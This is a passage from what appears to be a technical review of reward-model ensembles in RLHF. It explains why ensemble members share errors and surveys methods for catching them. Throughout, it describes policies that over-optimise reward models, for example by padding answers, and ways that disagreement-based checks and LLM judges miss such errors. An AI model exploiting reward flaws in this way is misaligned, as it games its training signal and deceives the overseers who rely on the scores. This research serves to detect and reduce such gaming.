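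Balancing is applied to the labels, so it would help every member of an ensemble at once. It removed the correlation on two datasets, but it lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points on all three and left the WebGPT model barely better than chance. The researchers got better results by adding pairs in which the winner was a response to the prompt and the loser was a response to a different prompt. This lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy, although policies trained on these reward models still wrote longer responses than the initial policy.

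Developers can balance a dataset for length by counting words, but they can balance it for flattery only after someone has identified which responses flatter the user.

### Features inherited from pretraining

A reward model's last layer calculates the score from features that the rest of the network produces. If the pretrained model gives two responses the same features, every member built on it starts by scoring them equally, whatever the weights of its last layer. Fine-tuning can teach the network to tell them apart, but only if the comparisons contain enough examples of the difference. The small reward models that apparently missed the wrong distance to the Seattle airport may have lacked features that distinguish a correct distance from a wrong one.

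Bootstrap samples do not help here, since they vary only the comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues make the same objection to calculated margins, such as the one Zhu and colleagues propose. These margins cover the uncertainty from a limited number of comparisons but not the uncertainty in the pretrained features.

Pretraining also gives reward models preferences that the labels do not contain. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* describes a test in which ten leading reward models scored single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Among the ten highest-scoring words for models built on Gemma, an average of five concerned relationships, such as "Love", and none concerned individual achievement or freedom. For models built on Llama, an average of 3.67 concerned relationships and 2.33 concerned achievement or freedom. The same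 difference appeared in the word probabilities of the pretrained models, before any preference training. It also appeared in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 and a Gemma 2 chat model, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and it generally grew with size.

In the researchers' own training runs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over about the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. With around 100,000 comparisons, the gap mostly closed, but a reward model built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after the same number. Two reward models that another group trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

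These tests concern one-word answers and a difference in values, which need not be an error. But they show that the members of a finetune ensemble built on Llama would start with a shared leaning, which their disagreement would not reveal. Using members from several model families would reveal it. More preference data would weaken it, but as the labels override what each member learned in pretraining, the members become more alike and share any bias in the labels.

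### Simple features extended past the data

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. If length is easy to compute and somewhat predicts the label, every ensemble member is likely to learn this pattern early, whatever its seed.

Singhal and colleagues saw signs of this when they tracked individual training pairs over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the difference between the two scores stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. The pairs with large differences were mostly those in which the label favoured the longer response. When the model scored the wrong response much higher, that response was usually the longer one. A small set of easy pairs therefore seems to have influenced the scores disproportionately. This may also explain why balancing failed on RLCD, although the policy's longer replies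 there could have contained more of what the labels rewarded.

A pattern that holds in the training data may not hold for responses outside it. All members must still extend the pattern to those responses, and networks with the same architecture and training method tend to extend it in the same way. A simple example is a network whose units output either zero or a weighted sum of their inputs, whichever is larger. As an input moves away from the data in a straight line, each unit eventually stays at zero or stays active, and from then on the network's output changes at a constant rate. Members that have learned similar slopes near the edge of the data will continue along similar lines, as they did in the length calculation above. Language models are more complicated, but the example shows how separately trained networks can make the same large error even when the labels are correct.

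Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that small models rely on length more than large ones. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, in which the policy's own probabilities imply a reward. They had each model write responses to new prompts and measured how much of the variation in implied reward a linear fit on length explained. Length explained much more for the smallest model than for the two larger ones. It also explained more when a strong KL penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity, or limited freedom to change, relies on simple features.

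This is indirect evidence about reward model ensembles. The implied reward is a sum over the tokens of a response, so arithmetic alone tends to make it vary with length, but that does not explain why the smallest model stood out. The result is consistent with the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, in which ensembles with the smallest members were the easiest to exploit.

Larger members should therefore reduce this kind of shared error. Training them on comparisons that include very long responses should also reduce it, because the members would no longer have to extrapolate. Correcting for length alone is not enough. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to training, over-optimisation continued, perhaps more strongly.

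### Spread does not measure distance from the data

The calculation of disagreement uses only the ensemble members' scores and does not compare the response with the training examples. Disagreement is therefore not guaranteed to increase as responses become less like the training data.

A Gaussian process, by contrast, does make that comparison. It assumes that similar inputs have similar values, with a formula for similarity. In the simplest version, with one noise-free training example and a typical length scale ℓ, the variance at distance x from the example is

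1 − e^(−x²/ℓ²),

as a fraction of the variance before any data. This is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ, and more than 0.999 at 3ℓ. The value observed at the example has no effect on the variance, so a clear trend in the data can't make the method confident far away from it.

An ensemble's spread can stay small at any distance from the training data if all members continue the same trend. Many language models also rescale their features to a roughly fixed size before the last layer. If two members share those features and differ only in the last layer's weights, the gap between their scores is bounded, however unusual the response is.

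Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimated it for inputs far from the training data. They suspect that optimisation moves responses into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. They expect the same weakness in other methods that don't account for distance from the training data, such as Monte Carlo dropout, which repeatedly switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much the output changes.

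Ensemble members can agree where there are no data, because they share a way of filling the gap. Dern and colleagues trace the common expectation that members will disagree there to a classical argument. With unlimited data, all members should converge on the same prediction, so where they differ, data must be lacking. Even if that is right, it does not follow that members will differ wherever data are lacking.

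### Ensemble diversity and a larger single model

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether diverse predictions make an ensemble more robust than a single network of equal accuracy. The study used image classifiers, including 137 networks trained on the small images of CIFAR-10 and 78 on ImageNet. It tested these networks, and ensembles of four, on familiar images and on shifted ones, such as blurred pictures or pictures from another collection.

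For single networks, accuracy on shifted images is close to a linear function of accuracy on familiar images. Ensembles followed nearly the same line, with coefficients that differed by at most 1%. They would have been above it if diversity made them more robust. Ensembles did better on shifted images than their members, but only by as much as their higher accuracy on familiar images predicted. Results were similar for measures that take the predicted probabilities into account.

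Abe and colleagues also mixed architectures, choosing four networks of similar accuracy at random for each ensemble. These ensembles showed no additional robustness either.

Dern and colleagues cite the same paper's comparison of an ensemble of four small networks with one network four times as wide. The ensemble and the wider network improved on a single small network for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones. In that experiment, disagreement mostly indicated where a larger network would do better. Disagreement is therefore unlikely to reveal a mistake that the larger network would also make.

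In another test, they split an ensemble's uncertainty into the members' disagreement and their average individual uncertainty, as Jain and Bates did, but measured disagreement by the variance of the predicted probabilities. The variance was higher on shifted images, as ensemble methods require. But among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, it was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images. Disagreement therefore added almost no information about whether an image was unfamiliar beyond what the members' own probabilities gave.

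That conclusion only partly applies to reward models. A reward model returns a single number for a response, without the probabilities that show a classifier's uncertainty about an image, so disagreement between ensemble members may be the only measure of uncertainty available. The finding on robustness is more directly relevant, and it agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues' result that five medium-sized reward models did about as well as one model of similar total size. However, none of the shifted images came from a search for errors, so these tests were milder than over-optimisation.

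### How much models from different developers differ

Building an ensemble from different developers' models varies the pretraining data, architecture and training method at once. Two papers from 2025 measured how much language models' errors differ as a result.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

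| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The last column is calculated as if every wrong option were equally likely to be chosen. Question writers usually include some plausible wrong options, which even unrelated models would choose more often, so part of the excess comes from the questions. This makes little difference for an ensemble, because its members still make the same mistakes whatever the cause.

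When two models of average accuracy both get a HELM question wrong, a regression predicts that they will choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time if they come from different companies and 62% if they come from the same one. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points and sharing an architecture added about 8. Accuracy mattered more than company on HELM, where the prediction rises from 60% to 74% for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

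Their third test is closer to what a reward model does. Twenty models from five companies rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings to obtain each model's errors. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the regression puts the correlation between these errors at 0.65. Coming from the same company raised it by only 0.02, which was not significant. If all pairs of members had a correlation of 0.65, averaging five of them would leave

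0.65 + 0.35/5 = 0.72

of a single model's error variance, and no number of additional members could bring it below 0.65. The true overlap is probably somewhat smaller. Any mistake in a human rating enters every model's apparent error and makes the models look more alike, as Afrin and Shihab showed for learned evaluators.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by being right:

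similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. On questions with two options, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of them (64% both right and 4% both wrong). If two models with this accuracy actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

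Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a quite different architecture might not be enough to make the mistakes diverse again. If the trend has continued, current models from different developers share more errors than the ones in these experiments did.

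Language models also tend to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. The judges' marks correlated with the similarity of mistakes at 0.84 on average. After the researchers controlled for the answering model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

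These were general language models, and only some of the tasks involved scoring. But developers build reward models from such models, so members from different companies probably start with many errors in common and then learn more of them from the labels. Mixed ensembles are still more diverse than finetune ensembles, but their members' errors are not nearly independent enough for agreement to be strong evidence.

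### Agreement after a search

Even a few shared errors can become a serious problem because optimisation changes which responses the members agree on. In an invented example, the initial policy writes 10,000 responses of four kinds.

| Kind of response | Number | Average score | Members agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, scored correctly | 9,880 | Low | Yes |
| Excellent, scored correctly | 10 | High | Yes |
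| Poor, overrated by some members | 100 | High | No |
| Poor, overrated by all members | 10 | High | Yes |

The members agree on 9,900 responses, and their score is wrong for only 10 of these, or 0.1%. A developer who checked a random sample would conclude that agreement is excellent evidence of a correct score.

A search that keeps only responses with high average scores leaves 120, of which 110 are poor. Requiring the members to agree as well removes the 100 poor responses on which they differ, leaving 20, of which 10 are poor. The ensemble therefore helps a great deal, cutting the share of poor responses from 92% to 50%. But the members share the errors that remain, so when they agree on a response the search has kept, their score is wrong half the time, compared with once in a thousand before the search.

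Stronger optimisation makes this worse if the responses that all members overrate have the highest scores. Suppose the 10 poor responses score 2 points above the 10 excellent ones and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.5. Under the optimal policy, the poor responses become e^(2/0.5), or about 55, times as likely as the excellent ones and make up 98% of the two groups. A penalty for disagreement would not change these proportions, because the members agree equally on both groups.

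Experiments on adversarial inputs, which are altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, show that networks often share the errors a search finds. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that images altered to cause errors in one classifier often caused errors in another trained on different examples. The alterations were chosen without using the second network, so the weakness was not an accident of one training run. Not every altered image transferred, but a search for images that cause errors in several networks at once would keep the ones that did.

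The closest evidence for reward models comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who found five flaws in optimised outputs. However, the policies that produced those outputs maximised the ensemble members' mean score, with no penalty for disagreement. To measure how much optimisation weakens agreement as evidence, researchers would need people to judge low-disagreement responses from both the start and the end of the same training run.

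## Ways to catch errors that the whole ensemble shares

When every member overrates a response, no rule for combining their scores can correct the error. Developers need information from outside the ensemble, and the most direct source is a person who reads the response.

### Labels for what the policy writes now

Choosing which responses to label by how much the ensemble disagrees makes shared errors less likely to be labelled. In the invented example with 10,000 responses, the members disagree about 100 poor responses and all overrate another 10. A developer who starts with the most disputed responses could label 100 without reaching any of those 10.

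A random sample can reach them, and it works far better after the search than before. If a share q of the responses has a flaw, n random labels include at least one flawed response with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n.

Shared errors take fewer labels to find after optimisation, because optimisation makes them more common. They make up 0.1% of the initial policy's responses, so a 95% chance of finding one takes about 3,000 labels. They make up half of the responses that remain after searching for high scores and filtering for agreement, so five labels give a 97% chance of finding one.

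A preference label compares two responses, and whether it can expose an error in one response's score depends on the other response. Suppose a padded answer has a true reward of 2 but every ensemble member scores it 5. The table assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and that the members score unpadded answers correctly.

| Padded answer compared with | Members' predicted chance that it wins | How often people choose it |
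|---|---|---|
| Another padded answer (true reward 2, score 5) | 50% | 50% |
| A good ordinary answer (3) | 88% | 27% |
| A very poor answer (−2) | 99.9% | 98% |

If every reward model in the ensemble overrates padding, the error shows clearly only when a padded answer is compared with a good ordinary one. Developers who draw both responses from the optimised policy will often get two padded answers, and the errors in their scores will cancel. A better comparison pairs an optimised response with a good one written before optimisation.

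Labellers who share the bias will repeat it, whichever answers the developer samples. If they mildly prefer longer answers, more labels on answers of ordinary length only confirm that preference. But optimised answers can be so long that the same labellers stop liking them. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar reversal when their labellers judged over-optimised summaries. The ensemble's members can learn from such labels where a trend reverses. The policy may then exploit a new flaw, so the sampling has to continue during training. Without continued labelling, Christiano and colleagues' Pong policy learned to play endless rallies.

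*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty is a good guide to which pairs to label. For each prompt, 30 open-weight language models wrote candidate answers, and an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model scored them. A selection rule picked two answers, a large language model judged which was better, and the ensemble trained on the result. The researchers then used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy by direct preference optimisation and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model on four policy benchmarks and on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models.

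| Pair chosen for labelling | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The researchers count differences of at least 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as significant. By these thresholds, choosing the most uncertain pair produced a clearly worse policy than random choice, and a reward model that was not significantly better. The best rule in the table picks the pair with the largest difference between the highest plausible score of one answer and the lowest plausible score of the other. With this rule or a similar one, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs gave better policies than 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that two answers far apart in quality give a clearer training signal than two strong answers of similar quality.

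Pairs with a large gap may be good training data, but they are poor tests for shared errors because an overrated answer usually beats a very poor one anyway, as in the last row of the earlier table. The experiment did not test for shared errors, since its candidates came from a fixed set of models rather than a policy optimised against the ensemble. The labels also came from one judge, whose biases would enter every dataset.

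### Distance from the data

Developers can also measure how far a response lies from the training data, which requires no new labels. The simplest method keeps one reward model and treats only its last layer as uncertain. Let z be the vector of features that the rest of the network computes for a response, and let θ be the last layer's weights, so that the score is θᵀz. Before training, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The comparisons narrow this distribution, and the standard deviation of the score becomes approximately

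u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + the sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ over all comparisons.

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses. The exact formula gives less weight to comparisons that the model predicts confidently, but *RewardUQ* omits those weights to save computation.

Suppose there is a single feature, λ = 1, and the two responses in each of 10,000 comparisons differ by 1 in that feature. Then H is 10,001, and a response with z = 1 has an uncertainty of 0.01. If the compared responses never differ in that feature, H is 1 and the uncertainty is 1. This uncertainty formula is nearly the linear margin of Zhu and colleagues. It covers every direction, whereas five ensemble members that share these features can disagree in only four.

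It does not solve the problem of a trend that reverses outside the data. In the invented length example, u grows in proportion to length, as the ensemble's standard deviation did.

A Gaussian process avoids this because its uncertainty returns almost to its initial level far from the training examples. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built an approximate version into a reward model. They pass the network's features h through a fixed layer of random cosine functions,

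φ(h) = √(2σ²/D) · cos(Wh + b),

where W and b are random, D is the number of functions and σ² sets their scale. Responses with similar features h get similar values of φ, and responses with very different features get nearly unrelated ones. The uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ),

where the matrix Σ summarises which values of φ the training data cover. Another constraint, spectral normalisation, limits how much the network's layers can distort distances between inputs.

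The model takes both responses as input and predicts the difference in their rewards, so it avoids the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards. It divides this difference by its uncertainty, u. A predicted difference of 2 gives the higher-reward response an 88% chance of being preferred when u is 1, but only 80% when u is 1.45. Unfamiliar pairs therefore get less extreme predictions. On two benchmarks unlike its training data, the model's average uncertainty was higher than on the training data, and its accuracy fell as uncertainty rose.

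### A penalty computed from one reward model

*AdvPO*, a method for using such an uncertainty in reinforcement learning, comes from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. It works with a reward model that developers have already trained. Their matrix M adds up zzᵀ over all the responses in the preference data, plus λI, and the error bound is

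|true reward − score| ≤ b√(zᵀM⁻¹z) + constant.

The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant because it is the same for every response, so it does not affect which ones look most uncertain. But the constant includes the error that remains when no choice of last-layer weights reproduces the true reward. If the features omit something important, the constant must be large, and the part that AdvPO calculates does not cover the error.

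M also differs from H in that it counts each response separately, while H counts only differences between compared responses. Using M can therefore hide missing evidence. If every response in the data opens with a polite greeting, greetings are well covered according to M. But comparing two responses with the same greeting gives no information about how much a greeting is worth.

An ordinary penalty lowers the reward of each uncertain response separately. AdvPO instead looks for the single set of last-layer weights, within the range allowed by b, that makes the policy look worst relative to a set of acceptable reference answers. If g is the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of the references, the policy's lowest plausible lead is

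θᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

Suppose that half of the policy's responses are 100 words longer than the references and half are 100 words shorter. A penalty computed separately for each response would apply to all of them. In AdvPO the differences cancel in g, so length adds no penalty. This is reasonable when the only possible error is in the weight on length, because a weight that is too high overrates the long responses by as much as it underrates the short ones.

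Zhang and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimate with a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy. During PPO, the estimate rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores grew. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, and on Reddit summaries it did not rise steadily. Using five models instead of three did not help.

They then trained reward models on human preferences and had people and GPT-4 compare the policies' answers. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

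| AdvPO compared with | Dialogue: won, lost | Summaries: won, lost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31, 20 | 75, 18 |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5, 25 | 55, 39 |
| Three smaller reward models with a variance penalty | 43, 30.5 | 77, 20 |

On summaries, AdvPO's lead over PPO shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO also used the reference answers, so much of the benefit came from the references. The comparison with the ensemble is also confounded by model size, because AdvPO used a 7-billion-parameter reward model and the ensemble's members had 3 billion each. The comparison is fair for a fixed memory budget, but it doesn't show that distance is a better signal than disagreement when all the reward models are the same size.

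*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tries to measure how familiar a response is, for use in best-of-n. A small network learns to predict the output of a frozen network built from the reward model's own layers. Its predictions should be more accurate for familiar responses than for unfamiliar ones, so its error can serve as a penalty. A variant without the reward model's features generally gave little or no benefit over selecting by reward alone.

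### When the features omit what matters

Distance in a feature space is only meaningful if the features separate good responses from bad ones. If a right and a wrong answer to "How far is the Seattle airport?" have almost the same features, they get almost the same score and uncertainty, whichever formula the developer uses.

*RewardUQ*'s experiments show how much the features matter. On RewardBench, an earlier test of reward models, the Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, although an ensemble of small networks on frozen features beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. Both methods did worse than methods that adjusted the language model itself when the starting point was a general-purpose Qwen model, but both improved markedly when it was a model already trained on about 26 million comparisons.

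This starting point can improve features but also hide errors. The Bayesian layer's uncertainty accounts only for the comparisons in its own training set, between about 62,000 and 273,000 in these experiments, so it does not increase if the features learned a bias from the earlier 26 million. *RewardUQ* also tested the reward models only on fixed comparisons and did not optimise a policy against any of them.

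Measuring distance from the training data does not help catch errors caused by biased labels, because these errors occur close to the data. For example, a reward model that has learned labellers' preference for longer responses from 10,000 comparisons has plenty of data supporting that mistake.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on 6,766 human comparisons. When their distance-based uncertainty for a pair of responses exceeded a threshold, they used DeepSeek-R1 to judge which response was better. DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger model that is more expensive to run and reasons before it answers.

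They tested this on RM-Bench, which contains 11,943 comparisons designed to expose a preference for style over content. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Pairs sent to the judge | All comparisons | Hard comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 44.9 |
| 44%, chosen at random | 77.1 | 59.1 |
| 44%, the most uncertain | 81.9 | 65.3 |
| All | 88.1 | 78.9 |

Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to the judge captured 69% of the improvement the judge could bring. This is clearly better than random selection, so the uncertainty did identify many errors. On the hard comparisons, however, the combined system remained 13.6 points below the judge alone. The reward model's own accuracy on these was below 50%, which suggests a consistent preference for the wrong style and not just noise. Many of its wrong choices had low uncertainty, so they were never sent to the judge.

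Lowering the threshold would catch more of these errors but take longer. Scoring the whole benchmark took 518 seconds with the reward model alone, 3,007 seconds with 44% of pairs sent to the judge, and 5,642 seconds with every pair sent. The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs than on random ones.

In reinforcement learning, sending 18% of pairs raised the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 28.1% to 29.8%. Sending about the same number of randomly chosen pairs gave 28.5%. The differences are small, and the experiment did not measure whether the policy over-optimised the combined reward.

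A stronger judge may share the reward model's flaws. If both favour longer responses, as Liu and colleagues' four judges probably did, sending a pair from the reward model to the judge does not remove the error. Xu and colleagues point out that people could label the uncertain pairs instead, which would add the policy's own responses to the training data. People would also have to label a small random share of the confident pairs to catch errors that the uncertainty does not flag.

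### Members built to differ

Developers can try to prevent shared errors by training the members differently. They can combine models from different developers, though these models' mistakes still overlap substantially. They can also train one member for each group of raters, such as doctors and patients. Disagreement between these members is useful, but it shows where the groups want different things rather than where data is missing. Under the worst-case rule, each group can in effect veto a response, but a response that every group overrates still passes.

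Members trained for different objectives may offer more protection, because their biases can point in opposite directions. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on preferences made Reddit summaries longer, while those trained on factual consistency made news summaries shorter. An ensemble with one member of each kind would probably disagree about both very long and very short summaries. The developer would have to put the members' scores on a common scale and decide how to weigh factual accuracy against readers' preferences.

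A more general method is to reward disagreement during training. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) describes a two-stage procedure. The first stage trains several predictors that all fit the labelled data but differ on unlabelled examples from the setting where the predictors will be used. The second uses a few new labels from that setting to choose between them. For a reward model, the unlabelled examples could be the optimised policy's responses.

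Suppose that in every training comparison the better answer is also the longer one. Ordinary training might produce five members that all reward length, because length is easier to learn. With this method, one member could learn to reward quality and another to reward length, since both would fit the labels perfectly. A few labels on long, empty answers would then show which member to keep. The method performed substantially better than alternatives on datasets with this kind of ambiguity.

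Rewarding members for disagreement works less well when the labels themselves are biased. If labellers prefer the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a member that learns this bias has an average loss of 0.673 on those pairs, compared with 0.693 for a member that correctly ignores length. A developer who selects members by how well they fit the labels would therefore discard the correct one. Keeping it requires a reward for disagreement strong enough to outweigh the labels, and such a reward could equally produce members that are wrong in new ways.

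*RewardUQ* includes a milder way to keep members different. Each member is a small network on top of a frozen network's features, and training penalises it for moving its weights away from their random starting values. The members converge where evidence from the comparisons outweighs this penalty. Without such evidence, their weights stay near their different starting points and the members disagree. They can therefore disagree about features that the data leave undetermined, but not about features that the frozen network lacks.

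### Training against disputed answers

Developers can search for bad answers that score highly before the policy finds them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes Adv-RM, which looks for responses that a reward model scores highly but other members of an ensemble score lower, and adds them to the reward model's training data. The search found low-quality responses that leading reward models scored highly, and training on them made later reinforcement learning more stable and improved the resulting policies. Adv-RM takes about three times as much compute as standard RLHF.

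This goes further than a penalty, which discourages a disputed response but leaves the reward model unchanged. Adding the response to training can also correct the scores of similar ones. But the search finds mistakes only through disagreement, and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* acknowledges that the search can miss responses that every reward model overrates. In the example with 10,000 responses, it could find the 100 disputed ones but would have no basis for selecting the other 10. Their scores would fall only if they resembled the disputed ones closely enough for the correction to carry over.

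### Removing a known bias

When developers know which feature all the members overvalue, they can remove its effect from the score. If the feature is length, for example, they can fit a line to the scores as a function of word count and subtract it. This corrects every member at once, but it also removes any credit that longer answers deserve for containing more information. A correction can also go too far, as it apparently did in some of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested.

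Optimisation also continues to exploit whatever biases remain. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure. For example, suppose that quality, length and the use of lists are independent and normally distributed among the initial policy's responses, each with a standard deviation of 1. The score is quality + length + 0.5 × lists, but the true reward is quality alone. For a given KL divergence from the initial policy, the policy with the highest average score shifts each feature's mean in proportion to its weight in the score, and the KL divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts. The table shows the shifts at 2 nats, in standard deviations.

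| Score | Quality | Length | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| With length | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Without length | 1.79 | 0 | 0.89 |

Removing length is worthwhile because it raises the true reward from 1.33 to 1.79. But the use of lists grows by a third, because the policy no longer uses part of its KL budget on length. If the developer keeps the weight of the KL penalty fixed instead, the use of lists stays at 0.67 and the KL divergence falls.

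### Averaging weights, lowering scores and rounding them

In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed WARM, which merges reward models by averaging their weights. Google later used it for Gemma 3. If the members share their features and differ only in their last layers, the merged network's score is exactly the mean of their scores. If the members differ throughout, the two are not equal, and merging generally requires that the members started from the same pretrained model. This rules out a pretrain ensemble, whose separately pretrained members would be more likely to expose errors inherited from pretraining.

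The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single member. But as Hahami and colleagues note, it gains robustness by losing the disagreement signal, and it still has any error that all the members shared. Developers could keep the original members and use them to check a sample of the policy's responses, without computing five scores at every training step.

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a reward model to give pessimistic scores, then let the policy maximise those scores without any KL penalty. On Reddit summaries, the resulting policy moved far from the data and still performed well. This is encouraging, because a KL penalty restricts good and bad changes alike. But pessimism where the comparisons leave uncertainty does not correct a preference they consistently support, such as the labellers' preference for longer summaries.

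Another approach is to ignore small differences in score. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) argues that reward models often give very different scores to equally good answers. In one example, a reward model scored answers to a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. It gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won titles that year. Jack Sock, who did not win a title, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. A policy can learn to exploit such differences even though they are unrelated to quality.

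The method scores each response several times with Monte Carlo dropout. It uses the variation between runs to group responses into clusters, and every response in a cluster gets the same reward. Disagreement between runs therefore determines which differences between responses are too small to affect the reward, instead of lowering a response's reward as a penalty would.

The theory divides responses into classes of equal quality whose average scores are s points apart. If the bias in every score is smaller than s/2, the classes do not overlap, and thresholds halfway between them remove all the bias. Viswanathan and colleagues compare this with treating two raw scores as tied whenever they differ by less than some tolerance. For two classes with evenly distributed bias, they average the chance of ranking a better response higher and the chance of recognising a tie. The best tolerance, two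 thirds of s, gives an average of 5/6, while the ideal thresholds give 1.

One simulated task mixed a reward for following instructions with a spurious reward for style. Training on the raw mixture produced answers that matched the rewarded style but followed the instructions less well. Clustering largely prevented this. In a more realistic test on instruction-following and maths benchmarks, clustered rewards were never significantly worse than raw ones and were often much better.

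Whether this can remove a shared error depends on the size of the bias. Suppose the quality classes are 1 point apart. If padding adds 0.4 points to an answer's score, ideal thresholds leave the answer in its proper class, and the policy gains nothing by padding. If padding adds 3 points, the answer is placed three classes too high and gets the full reward of that class. Repeated runs of the same network may all give it nearly the same inflated score, so the variation between them would not reveal the mistake.
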